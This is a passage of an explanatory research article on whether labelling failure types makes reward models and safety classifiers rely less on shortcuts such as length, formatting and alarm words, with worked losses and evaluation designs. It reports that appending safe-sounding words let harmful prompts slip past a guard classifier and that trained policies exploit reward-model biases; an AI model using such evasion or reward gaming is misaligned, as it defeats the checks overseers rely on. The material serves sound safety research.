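# Do fine-grained failure labels make reward models and safety classifiers less prone to shortcuts?

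## Reward models, safety classifiers and the shortcuts they learn

A reward model scores another model's answers. A safety classifier, or guard, decides whether a prompt or an answer violates a content policy. Both are overseers, meaning models that judge another model's inputs or outputs. A system ultimately acts on the overseer's verdict, a coarse decision such as better or worse, flawed or sound, safe or unsafe.

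Most reward models and safety classifiers learn from coarse labels, which give only a verdict. A fine-grained label also names the type of flaw or violation, such as "factual error" or "incitement to violence". A known weakness of coarse labels is that a model can often predict them from surface features of a text, such as its length or a few alarming words, without detecting what is wrong with it. The question is whether training a model to name the flaw makes it rely less on these shortcuts.

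### What the two losses leave open

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. In the standard design, they keep the body of the network, which turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, and attach one linear layer that maps those numbers to a single score, r (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*).

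The training data are comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, though some datasets use a substitute for the annotator. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, worked with three such datasets, one of which takes upvotes on a technical forum as the choice. Training then minimises, over all pairs, the loss

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

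If a reward model gives both answers in a comparison the same score, its training loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the better answer scores 2 points higher, and to 0.02 if it scores 4 points higher. Because the loss depends only on this gap, the model can lower it by rewarding anything that widens the gap, whether accuracy, tone or the number of paragraphs. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions fit the same comparisons, and that collecting more comparisons does not settle which is right.

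A preference label records which answer an annotator chose but not why, and the reason is not always the one a developer hopes for. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with the answers they chose and found that response length, which the survey had not asked about, had the strongest link to their choices. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer and tended to do worse on the safety-critical items of a grading rubric. A reward model trained only on "A beats B" cannot distinguish these cases from ones where A won on its merits.

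Developers use the final scores to train a language model by reinforcement learning, pick the best of several sampled answers, or filter data.

A safety classifier learns from single texts with a label y, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. It outputs a probability p that the text is unsafe, and training minimises binary cross-entropy:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

At run time the system compares p with a threshold, often 0.5, and blocks or passes the text. The label is one bit, so a death threat and a request for malware both carry y = 1, and the loss pushes p upward in the same way for each. The loss does not distinguish a classifier that recognises threats and malware from one that recognises the phrasing the dataset's makers happened to use.

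### Why training finds the cue

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue, a feature that happens to accompany the label in the training distribution. The rule works on that distribution but fails when the cue no longer accompanies the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account, and illustrates it with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned location and ignored shape. An ordinary held-out test set did not reveal this, since location predicted the label there too.

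Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) apply the definition to reward models in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. A reward model has a shortcut if it ranks pairs of answers well when they resemble the training data, but much worse when length, flattery or tone no longer correlates with the preferred answer.

Models are more likely to learn a cue that is frequent, easy to compute and sufficient for a low loss. They can rely on an easier cue even when another is more reliable. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with generated data containing a core feature that gave the right class 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut feature, varying how prominently each appeared in the input. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time but 64 times larger in scale, networks relied on it much more than a statistically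 optimal classifier would. Linear models were relatively free of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and greater depth made it worse. This is a concern for reward models and safety classifiers built from large language models.

A shortcut that is enough to lower the loss can keep the model from learning much else, because pairs with a low loss have little effect on training. In the pairwise loss, the pull that a pair exerts on the scores is σ(−gap), which is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.018 when the better answer leads by 4 points. If length alone opens a gap of 4, the pair has lost more than 95% of its influence before the network has learned anything about accuracy. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) gives the same intuition for safety training, where the model learns to rely on formatting and sensitive words, the loss drops early, and too little training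 signal remains for it to learn to recognise harmful intent.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put this trade-off into a formula. They treat a learner as choosing the rule with the smallest total cost, L + N·D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N the number of training examples, and D the extra bits per example that the rule wastes by predicting labels imperfectly. A shortcut has a small L and a larger D. The learner drops it for the intended rule only when

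N > (L_intended − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_intended).

Suppose the intended rule takes 30,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.3 bits per example. The model then switches from the shortcut to the intended rule at 100,000 examples. If the shortcut cue tracks the label more closely, the intended rule saves fewer bits per example and the switch comes later. In experiments on coloured handwritten digits, trained networks changed features along the path the formula predicts. Digits are very different from preference data, so the formula is more useful for reasoning about reward models and safety classifiers than for making numerical predictions about them.

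A cue's presence in the data does not prove that a model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) give the example of the word "never", which correlates with the label "contradiction" in a large dataset of sentence pairs. To test whether a model uses such cues, they edited them out of a text while keeping its meaning and checked whether the prediction changed. The language models BERT and RoBERTa had the same training data, but BERT relied on cues for contradiction that did not affect RoBERTa.

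### Length in reward models, keywords in safety classifiers

Length is the best-documented spurious cue in reward models. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined, annotators or their substitutes had a mild preference for longer answers, choosing them in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs. Yet when the resulting reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, score and length correlated at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, and the strongest correlation came from the dataset with the mildest preference. Training patterns may explain this. The models had near-zero confidence on most pairs and high confidence on a small set of easy ones, where the longer answer was usually preferred. When a model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher.

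Those models date from 2023, and a more recent study found length bias in both directions. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on choosing between right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems, first with a concise right answer and then with a padded version of it, about 477 words instead of 171. An unbiased model would be equally accurate both times, but all five showed a significant difference. An older model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at normal lengths but often picked the right answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to discourage verbosity, scored the padded answers lower. Other surface features also affect scores. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) neutralised formatting, tone and stock phrases in preferred answers while keeping the content, and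 found large shifts in the score gap and some reversed preferences.

For safety classifiers, the corresponding cue is vocabulary. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) ranked the words in the training data of two classifiers, WildGuard and NemoGuard, by how strongly they were associated with the harmful or safe label. They then combined up to 100 harm-associated words at random into prompts such as "controversial target from against:". These prompts contain no request and should pass, but both classifiers rejected more of them as the number of harm-associated words grew. Strings of words drawn at random from the vocabulary did not have the same effect, so nonsense alone does not explain the rejections.

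The reverse manipulation also worked. When the researchers appended words associated with safe prompts to 683 harmful prompts, NemoGuard missed 135 of them, up from about 40 implied by its original detection rate on that benchmark. WildGuard was much more robust, missing about 20 at worst.

The strongest signs of safety in WildGuard's data were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can", and the signs of harm included "write", "create" and "generate". Much of the data is synthetic, and its generator tended to phrase safe requests as questions and harmful ones as commands. A developer who listed suspicious words would have missed "write". Alarming words also act as cues. *DeShortcut-Align* names "exploit" and "vulnerability", which appear in many innocent questions about software.

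WildGuard's errors fit this account. On the XSTest benchmark, where safe prompts have a similar share of safe-associated words to the training data, 98% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. On ORBench, where that share is half as large, only 40% of flagged prompts were harmful. ORBench collects prompts meant to provoke false alarms, so vocabulary may not explain the whole drop. Tasawong and colleagues also tried subtracting the estimated effect of harm-associated words from the classifier's output. Averaged over six benchmarks, the share of flagged prompts that were harmful rose from 69% to 75%, but the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 94% to 86%. The shortcut had helped the classifier catch harmful prompts, and the subtraction didn't give it another way to recognize them.

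Simpler detectors also rely on shortcuts. *The Illusion of Intent* tested how well probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, separate harmful from harmless prompts. Removing lexical cues lowered their score from 1.0, which is perfect separation, to below 0.10. Guessing would score 0.5, so the probes were ranking the prompts in nearly reverse order. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) studies another cue, refusal wording, in classifiers that judge answers.

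### Why optimisation makes a small bias large

A reward model that merely ranked existing answers would do limited damage with a slight taste for length. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does more than rank. It changes the language model, here called the policy, so that it produces answers with high scores, subject to a penalty of strength β for drifting from its starting point. Lamparth and colleagues write out the ideal result: the trained policy gives answer y a probability proportional to

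(starting probability of y) × e^(r(y)/β).

If the starting model produces two equally good answers equally often, and the reward model scores the longer one 0.2 points too high, then with β = 0.05 the trained policy produces the longer answer e^4, or about 55, times as often as the shorter one. Real training shifts the policy in the same direction, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that it stops short of this ideal by an amount that depends on the policy's capacity and the training procedure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds that optimisation can magnify a bias but cannot create one, so the problem originates in the learned reward and the labels used to train it.

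Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gained in training came from length. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain remained on one dataset and about half remained on the technical-forum data. They then replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, up to a target. On the first dataset, the resulting policy beat the untrained model in 56% of simulated comparisons, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward.

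Optimising a policy far enough against a reward model lowers the real quality of its outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) named this overoptimisation and studied it using a large "gold" reward model in place of the human judge. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score in that study first rises with the square root of the policy's distance from its starting point, then declines.

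Suppressing one cue does not stop training from rewarding others. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length during training, answers became shorter as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Most repairs begin with a list of cues to remove, and optimisation can exploit cues that are not on the list, which is a reason for interest in finer labels.

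Developers don't usually train a policy against a safety classifier in this way, but a user who rewords a forbidden request until the classifier allows it does a similar search by hand.

### Four things a finer label can add

Suppose a user asks how long cooked chicken keeps in the refrigerator. The usual advice is three to four days. An assistant replies with four paragraphs on containers, temperature and reheating, and says that the chicken keeps for ten days. The coarse label for this answer is "flawed" or, in a comparison, "worse than a one-line answer that gives the usual advice". A reward model that has learned to treat length as a sign of quality would prefer the longer, incorrect answer.

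An annotator could give more detail by labeling the flaw's type (a factual error), its location (the sentence containing "ten days") and its severity (high, since someone may fall ill). The annotator could also write a reason, such as "Cooked chicken keeps three to four days, and eating it after ten risks food poisoning." Location labels also train process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole.

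Severity labels record how bad a flaw is and location labels record where it occurs, but neither identifies the kind of flaw. A written reason can include severity, location and type, but is harder to check and train on. The focus here is on type labels, with the others included mainly for comparison. Types come from a short fixed list, so annotators can apply them quickly and a network can predict them like any other class. Many content policies already have such a list of violation categories.

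### Three routes into training

The label "factual error" can enter training in three ways.

The first makes the types output classes. Instead of one probability for "flawed", the model outputs one for each type and one for "sound". For the chicken answer these might be 0.45 for factual error, 0.15 for irrelevance, 0.10 for dangerous instructions and 0.30 for sound. The verdict is a sum: the probability of a flaw is 0.70. (A reward model can use the logarithm of the "sound" probability as its score.) Training penalises −log 0.45 = 0.80, where a coarse label would have penalised −log 0.70 = 0.36. The difference has a simple meaning:

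−log p(factual error) = −log p(flawed) − log p(factual error, given flawed).

The finer label adds the second term, which is 0.44 here. A cue that separates flawed answers from sound ones can reduce the first term to zero without changing the second.

Another approach is to have the network predict the failure type as an auxiliary task, an extra prediction meant to shape what the network learns for the main one. The body of the network feeds two output layers. One predicts the verdict, such as "flawed", and the other predicts the type, such as "factual error". Training minimises the verdict loss plus a weighted type loss, and developers can discard the type layer afterwards. The verdict layer never receives the type label, so any benefit has to come through the features the two layers share.

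In the remaining design, the verdict depends on the type. The model first predicts "factual error" and then derives "flawed" from it. In the strict version, the model bases the verdict only on the predicted types. In a looser version, common where the overseer is a language model that writes out its judgement, the model writes the type before the verdict but can still use the whole chicken answer when deciding the verdict.

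### The hypothesis and the obvious doubt

The strongest form of the hypothesis compares two reward models or safety classifiers with the same architecture and the same examples, one trained on verdicts and the other on types of flaw. Under the hypothesis, the one trained on types will rely less on spurious cues, including cues nobody thought to list, and its verdicts will be at least as accurate. The reasoning is that length may separate flawed answers from sound ones but is little help in telling a factual error from an irrelevance. To make that distinction, the network has to represent the content, and it can then use the same features to reach its verdict.

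The formula of Marty and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the benefit, although they tested only a two-way label and extending it to more labels is an inference. Suppose half the examples are flawed and the flaws fall evenly into eight types. A shortcut that can't distinguish the types then needs 3 more bits to encode the label of each flawed example, or 1.5 bits per example on average. In the earlier illustration, this increases the intended rule's advantage from 0.3 to 1.8 bits per example, and the switch to that rule comes at about 17,000 examples instead of 100,000. This assumes that the intended rule takes no more bits to describe than before. But recognising eight kinds of flaw is harder than recognising flaws in general, and if the rule's extra description length relative to the shortcut also grows sixfold, the gain disappears.

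The network may also learn to predict the verdict and the flaw type separately. The loss for output classes splits into a term for each, so a network could predict the verdict from length and the type from content. It would then have features that distinguish flaws but not use them for the verdict. The hypothesis depends on the network reusing those features, which the loss doesn't require.

Flaw types may also have shortcuts of their own. Factual errors may cluster in answers full of dates and figures, and irrelevant answers may share few words with the question. The risk is clearer in safety data, where a classifier could learn to identify the weapons category by the word "gun" and the self-harm category by its typical vocabulary. Finer labels might therefore replace one crude cue, such as length, with a dozen cues that each predict their flaw type better than length predicts quality. A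 reward model or classifier that relied on these cues could well be more accurate on an ordinary test set. Distinguishing it from one that recognises the flaws requires tests in which the cue and label disagree, using measures such as worst-group accuracy, or in which only the cue changes, using measures such as the flip rate.

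## How to test whether finer labels reduce shortcut use

Ordinary test accuracy can hide a shortcut because the test data usually share the training data's cue. If the cue agrees with the label in a share π of the test cases, then

accuracy = π × (accuracy where cue and label agree) + (1 − π) × (accuracy where they conflict).

When π = 0.9, a rule that uses only the cue is right 90% of the time. A model that relies more on the cue loses accuracy only on the other 10% of cases, and a small gain on the 90% can offset that loss in overall accuracy.

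### Accuracy on the worst-served group

One remedy is to sort the test cases by true label y and cue a, and report the lowest accuracy in any group:

worst-group accuracy = min over (y, a) of P(ŷ = y | y, a),

where ŷ is the model's verdict. The table gives invented counts for two models that judge 1,000 answers, in a test set where flawed answers are usually short and sound ones usually long.

| Group | Answers | Correct, trained on verdicts | Correct, trained on types |
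|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed and short | 450 | 405 (90%) | 441 (98%) |
| Sound and long | 450 | 405 (90%) | 441 (98%) |
| Flawed and long | 50 | 35 (70%) | 20 (40%) |
| Sound and short | 50 | 35 (70%) | 25 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 880 (88.0%) | 927 (92.7%) |

The model trained on types has the higher average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy is 40%, compared with 70% for the model trained on verdicts. If the four groups were the same size, the model trained on types would average 71.5% and the model trained on verdicts 80%. A rule that labeled every short answer flawed and every long answer sound would get 900 right, more than the model trained on verdicts, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

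Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found this pattern in real data. They trained networks of different sizes to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were the rarest group. Larger networks had a lower average error, but their worst-group error rose from 25.6% to over 60%, even though the training loss weighted rare and common groups equally. The large networks made no errors on the blond men in the training set, apparently because they had memorised them.

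A repair can raise accuracy on the worst group while lowering average accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava trained a toxic-comment classifier that was 92.6% accurate on average but only 59.0% accurate on the worst of 16 groups, each defined by a comment's label and the identity it mentioned. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy to 71.8% but lowered the average to 91.0%, so a developer who compared only averages would have kept the original classifier.

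Worst-group accuracy has three weaknesses. Groups can differ in more than the cue. Long flawed answers, for example, may simply be harder to judge than short ones. The groups that matter most are also small, and with 50 answers, a measured accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about 7 points. Finally, someone has to know the cue to form the groups.

### Changing only the cue

The flip rate deals with differences in difficulty by comparing each text with an edited copy of itself:

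flip rate = (1/n) × Σ 1[v(xᵢ) ≠ v(x̃ᵢ)],

where x̃ᵢ is the text xᵢ with only the cue changed, v is the verdict, and the bracket counts 1 when the verdict changes. For a reward model, the verdict is which of two answers scores higher. Developers can also measure changes too small to flip a verdict. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used the score gap between two versions of an answer with the same wording, one with Markdown formatting (headings, bold type, lists) and one in plain text.

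They also added minor polite phrases to the wrong answers in a set of comparisons, which lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. The flip rate was therefore at least 4.5%. It could have been higher, because flips from wrong to right offset flips from right to wrong in the accuracy figure, while both count toward the flip rate.

The edit must leave the correct verdict unchanged, which can be difficult. In film reviews, "terrible" goes with a negative label because it expresses the opinion the classifier should detect. When Ravuru and Srivastava rewrote reviews to remove such words but keep the opinion, none of the 13 word patterns they tested had a significant effect on the classifiers' predictions. A human reviewer checked 100 of their edited texts from two other tasks and found that 94 kept the original label and 98 had lost the cue. A 6% rate of label errors is tolerable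 if the flip rate is 30%, but too high for comparing two models whose flip rates differ by 2 points.

A model that calls everything safe has a flip rate of zero, so the measure means little without accuracy beside it.

### Style against substance in RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known reward-model test that separates cue from content. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the statement wrong, lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong statement then raised the score to 4.66.

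The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. Both answers come in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits:

- In Easy comparisons, the right answer has the richer style.
- In Normal comparisons, the styles match.
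- In Hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the richer style.

A reward model that judged only content would score equally well on Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. If it judged only style, it would score 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal, where it would have to guess, and 0% on Hard. The leading model in 2024 scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. On Hard mathematics comparisons, it scored 28.4%, far below chance.

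The comparisons between concise and detailed answers do not perfectly isolate the effect of length, because GPT-4o wrote the concise answers by summarising the detailed ones. In the chat domain, concise right answers average 40 tokens (word pieces) and detailed wrong ones average 406, so a wrong answer may contain more useful material alongside its factual error. The comparisons between plain text and Markdown avoid this problem.

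The 2024 scores no longer describe the best reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents an 8-billion-parameter model that scores 97.6%, 96.9% and 93.5%. It was trained on 26 million curated comparisons, plus some discarded ones with the preference reversed. These labels are coarse, so a high Hard score does not require finer ones. A developer who changed the labels and the data together could not tell which had helped.

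The splits can also show changes that the average hides. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reweighted the training comparisons of a reward model to reduce its reliance on style. Over five training runs, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, while the overall score changed by only 0.4. The weights were chosen using the model's losses on RM-Bench itself, so the result shows that style reliance changed but does not independently test the method. Sun and colleagues got a similar pattern by suppressing formatting features inside six existing reward models. Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average and Easy accuracy fell by 5.1.

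A higher Hard score alone doesn't show that a model relies less on style. In a cruder version of that intervention, Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain text from one model's activations. Hard accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, but Easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8%. The model had largely replaced its preference for rich formatting with a preference against it. Less reliance on style should narrow the gap between Easy and Hard without lowering Normal accuracy.

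RM-Bench also evaluated Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scores correctness and verbosity separately. The model's correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety domain. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Separate outputs should keep correctness and verbosity from influencing each other's scores, but they did not ensure that the model could detect correctness.

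### Finding cues that nobody has listed

All of these measurements need a known cue, but UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's method, searches for unknown ones. A language model reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "more than three bullet points." It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A second language model checks that the code matches the description, and UNMASK removes duplicates.

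Each remaining pattern must be significantly associated with a label, after correction for the number of patterns tried, and again on held-out data. On a large dataset of sentence pairs, ten of 625 proposed patterns remained. The last step is the editing test that distinguished BERT from RoBERTa. Neither model showed significant reliance on the pattern that had the strongest association of the ten.

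The researchers also ran the search on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models with six subsets. For each cue, they report an odds ratio, which is the odds that an answer with the cue is preferred, divided by the same odds for answers without it. For cues of bad answers, the ratio uses the odds of rejection instead. In the safety subset, a refusal phrase in reply to a request for personal information had an odds ratio of 161, and apologetic words had a ratio of 25.5. In the mathematics subset, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had a ratio of 22.7. In the Focus subset, answers longer than 300 words were more likely to be rejected, with a ratio of 6.39. The researchers found no cues in the subset on following precise instructions, although they tried 95 patterns.

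This search did not use a reward model, so the results describe cues in the benchmark, not the behavior of any model. The cues still matter when comparing coarse and fine labels, because a reward model biased towards short answers would score higher on Focus, and one biased towards apologies would score higher on safety. A higher RewardBench 2 score after training on flaw types could come from either bias.

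UNMASK cannot find every cue. A pattern has to fit into a line of code, which excludes most matters of tone and topic.

### Leaving out a dataset

Another approach doesn't require anyone to name the cue. If a safety classifier learns from several datasets, each with its own wording and formatting, a developer can withhold one dataset entirely and test on it:

scoreᵢ = accuracy on dataset Dᵢ of a classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ.

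Repeating this for each dataset gives leave-one-dataset-out testing. Cues peculiar to the training datasets are of little use on the one left out.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used leave-one-dataset-out testing on linear probes that classify malicious prompts from a language model's activations. The data were 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), hidden instructions in emails or tool outputs, and ordinary questions. Fomin merged two closely related datasets and left out each of the resulting 17 in turn.

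The classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. AUC is the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one. Leaving whole datasets out of training lowered the AUC to 0.912, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165. For the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points lower when the classifier had not trained on that dataset.

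To test whether the classifier could have been recognising datasets, Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many parts that are easier to interpret, and 89.1% using the raw activations. Eleven of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so knowing a prompt's dataset often reveals its label. But these single-label datasets do not explain the whole drop, which was still 12.5 points on a group of five datasets that contained both labels.

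Fomin then looked for individual shortcuts among the 50 features with the largest weights in the classifier. For feature j, the measure was

retentionⱼ = min over i of (weight of j when dataset i is left out ÷ weight of j with all the data).

A feature that detects attacks should keep most of its weight whichever dataset is left out. Fourteen of the 50 features (28%) lost at least half their weight when one of the datasets was left out, and Fomin counted these as shortcuts. The share ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cutoff, and at the same 50% cutoff it was 44% for another language model. Removing all fourteen changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the drop. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the data and erasing the directions that identify datasets, also failed to close the gap.

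Part of any such drop may occur because the held-out dataset contains a kind of attack that the others lack, which a classifier without shortcuts could miss too. The results also vary a great deal. When one dataset was left out of training, the classifier built on Llama caught 98.9% of its attacks, while one built on a small Qwen model caught none. Results from a single held-out dataset are therefore weak evidence about whether finer labels reduce shortcut use.

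If each dataset covers only one type of violation, a model can predict the type by recognizing the dataset. Training on type labels would then reward the shortcut the test is meant to detect, so every type needs to appear in several datasets.

### A matched comparison

These measurements show how much a model relies on cues. To attribute a difference to finer labels, a developer has to train models that differ only in their labels. The comparison needs the same examples, the same starting model, the same training budget and at least three versions, or arms:

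- **Coarse labels.** The model learns "flawed" or "sound".
- **True types.** The model learns "factual error", "irrelevance" and so on, or "sound".
- **Random types.** Every verdict stays correct, but the developer shuffles the type labels among the flawed examples, so each type is as common as before and carries no meaning.

The random arm is needed because extra outputs can change training even if they teach the model nothing. With eight equally common random types, the network can bring its average type loss on flawed examples below log 8, or 2.08, only by memorising the labels. If random types reduced the flip rate as much as true ones, the meaning of the types could not be the reason. But memorising noise may also harm the model, so outperforming random types is weak evidence that true types help unless they also outperform coarse labels.

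Each arm needs several runs with different random seeds, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of any new layers. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, Hard accuracy after reweighting had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across five seeds. Worst-group accuracy can vary even more, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points across three seeds for one comparison method that Ravuru and Srivastava tested. Pairing runs that share a seed removes some of this noise. The estimated difference between two arms is then the mean of the differences for each seed, and its standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by the square root of the number of seeds.

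Three arms with five seeds each require 15 training runs, and repeating them with each of 17 datasets left out in turn requires 255. That is easy for linear classifiers, which train in minutes, but takes a lot of compute for a large reward model.

### Other reasons finer labels could help

Even a careful comparison leaves several explanations open. The simplest is that finer labels hold more information, 1.5 bits more per example in the earlier case of eight flaw types. That is in one sense the reason to use them, but annotators need time to supply the extra detail. If naming a type took three times as long as giving a verdict, the fair comparison for 10,000 typed examples would be 30,000 coarse ones. According to Marty and colleagues' formula, more coarse examples can also move a model from a shortcut to the intended rule.

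Asking for a type may also improve the verdicts themselves, because an annotator who has to name the flaw reads more carefully. An experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests how large this effect could be. When annotators saw only the conversation and two answers, their labels raised a reward model's average score by 0.4 points. When they also had guidance and could use search engines and language models, the gain was 3.2 points, although the reward model still learned only from comparisons. Collecting typed labels once and merging the types to make the coarse labels avoids this confound, because both arms then have identical verdicts.

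Computation matters most when the overseer writes out the flaw type before its verdict, because it then processes more text for each case, both in training and in use. The extra computation might help regardless of the text's content. To control for this, the overseer in another arm could write something of the same length that doesn't name a flaw, such as a summary of the answer. Predicting the type with an extra output layer adds very little computation, but the weight on that layer's loss is another setting to tune, so the coarse arm should get as many tuning attempts.

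The hardest confound to remove arises when a stronger language model writes the type labels. The smaller model then learns some of the stronger model's information about errors, and it might have learned as much from another kind of detailed output. Comparing against merged or shuffled types doesn't solve this, because merging and shuffling also remove that information. One option is to have people assign the types. Another is to add an arm trained on the stronger model's probability that each answer is flawed, which passes on some of the information without naming any flaw.

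## Training on subclasses and summing them into a verdict

When flaw types serve as output classes, a network with four types and a "sound" class has five outputs. Each output k produces a raw score z_k, known as a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

Training minimises −log p(k) for the labelled class, and the verdict is "flawed" if the probabilities of the four flaw types add up to more than 0.5. The model differs from a coarse classifier only in its output layer. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known network that matched dermatologists at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Training on very specific disease labels was crucial to its performance.

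Some developers skip the sum and take the verdict of the most probable class, which can give a different result. If each of the four flaw types gets a probability of 0.15 and "sound" gets 0.40, the sum gives "flawed" (0.60), but the most probable class is "sound". Because there are several flaw types and only one sound class, the top-class rule favours "sound" whenever the network spreads the probability of a flaw across several types.

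### What a cue can still do

As in the chicken example, the chain rule of probability splits the loss on a flawed answer into a verdict term, −log p(flawed), and a type term, −log p(type | flawed). The loss on a sound answer has only a verdict term, −log p(sound). A cue that lowers the verdict term under coarse labels lowers it just as much under fine labels.

Suppose half the answers in a dataset are flawed, and length predicts the verdict 95% of the time: 95% of flawed answers are short and 95% of sound ones are long. The four flaw types are equally common, and length has nothing to do with which type an answer has. A model that uses only length does best by giving a probability of 0.95 to the verdict that length suggests. Its average verdict loss is

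−0.95 log 0.95 − 0.05 log 0.05 = 0.199 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The model can't tell the types apart, so its type loss on each flawed answer is log 4, or 1.386. Since only half the answers are flawed, this adds 0.693 on average.

| What the model uses | Verdict loss | Type loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.199 | 0.693 | 0.892 |
| Length for the verdict, content for the type | 0.199 | 0 | 0.199 |
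| Content for both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that moves from length alone to the mixed strategy removes 78% of its loss without changing any verdicts. It still gets every long flawed answer and every short sound answer wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. Using content for the verdict too would reduce the remaining 0.199 nats of loss, but coarse training provides exactly the same incentive. Any advantage of the finer labels must therefore come through shared features. A network that has already learned content features for naming the type may learn to use them for the verdict more easily than it could learn them from scratch.

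The type term does at least keep the model learning those features. On a flawed answer, the verdict term raises the flaw probability with a strength of 1 − p(flawed), and the type term raises the probability of the right type with a strength of 1 − p(type | flawed). If the model has learned to use length as a cue and gives a short flawed answer p(flawed) = 0.95, the verdict term's strength is only 0.05. With p(type | flawed) = 0.25, the type term's strength is still 0.75, so a cue unrelated to the types can't remove most of the training signal the way it can under coarse labels.

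### When type features also detect flaws

The type term ignores sound answers, so the features learned from it may not help the verdict. A feature can perfectly separate factual errors from irrelevance and still be as common in sound answers as in flawed ones.

In a favourable case, each flaw type has a feature that never occurs in sound answers, such as a statement that contradicts a known fact. Suppose the network adds 10 to a type's logit when that type's feature is present, and always gives "sound" a logit of 5. For an answer with one such feature,

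p(flawed) = (e^10 + 3) / (e^10 + 3 + e^5) = 0.993.

For an answer with none of the flaws, p(flawed) = 4 / (4 + e^5) = 0.026. The weights that distinguish the flaw types already give the right verdict without using length.

In an unfavourable case, the network tells the types of flaw apart by subject, such as dates for factual errors and medicine for dangerous instructions. If sound answers discuss these subjects as often as flawed ones do, knowing the subject leaves the chance of a flaw at 50%, and length is again the only feature that helps predict the verdict.

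Many features will fall between these cases, and even a good one may not displace the cue. Take a feature that appears in 80% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones, and assume that it is independent of length among flawed answers and among sound ones. By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence then adds its log-likelihood ratio to the log-odds of a flaw:

- The feature adds log(0.80/0.10) = 2.08 when present, and log(0.20/0.90) = −1.50 when absent.
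- Length adds log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 when the answer is short, and −2.94 when it is long.

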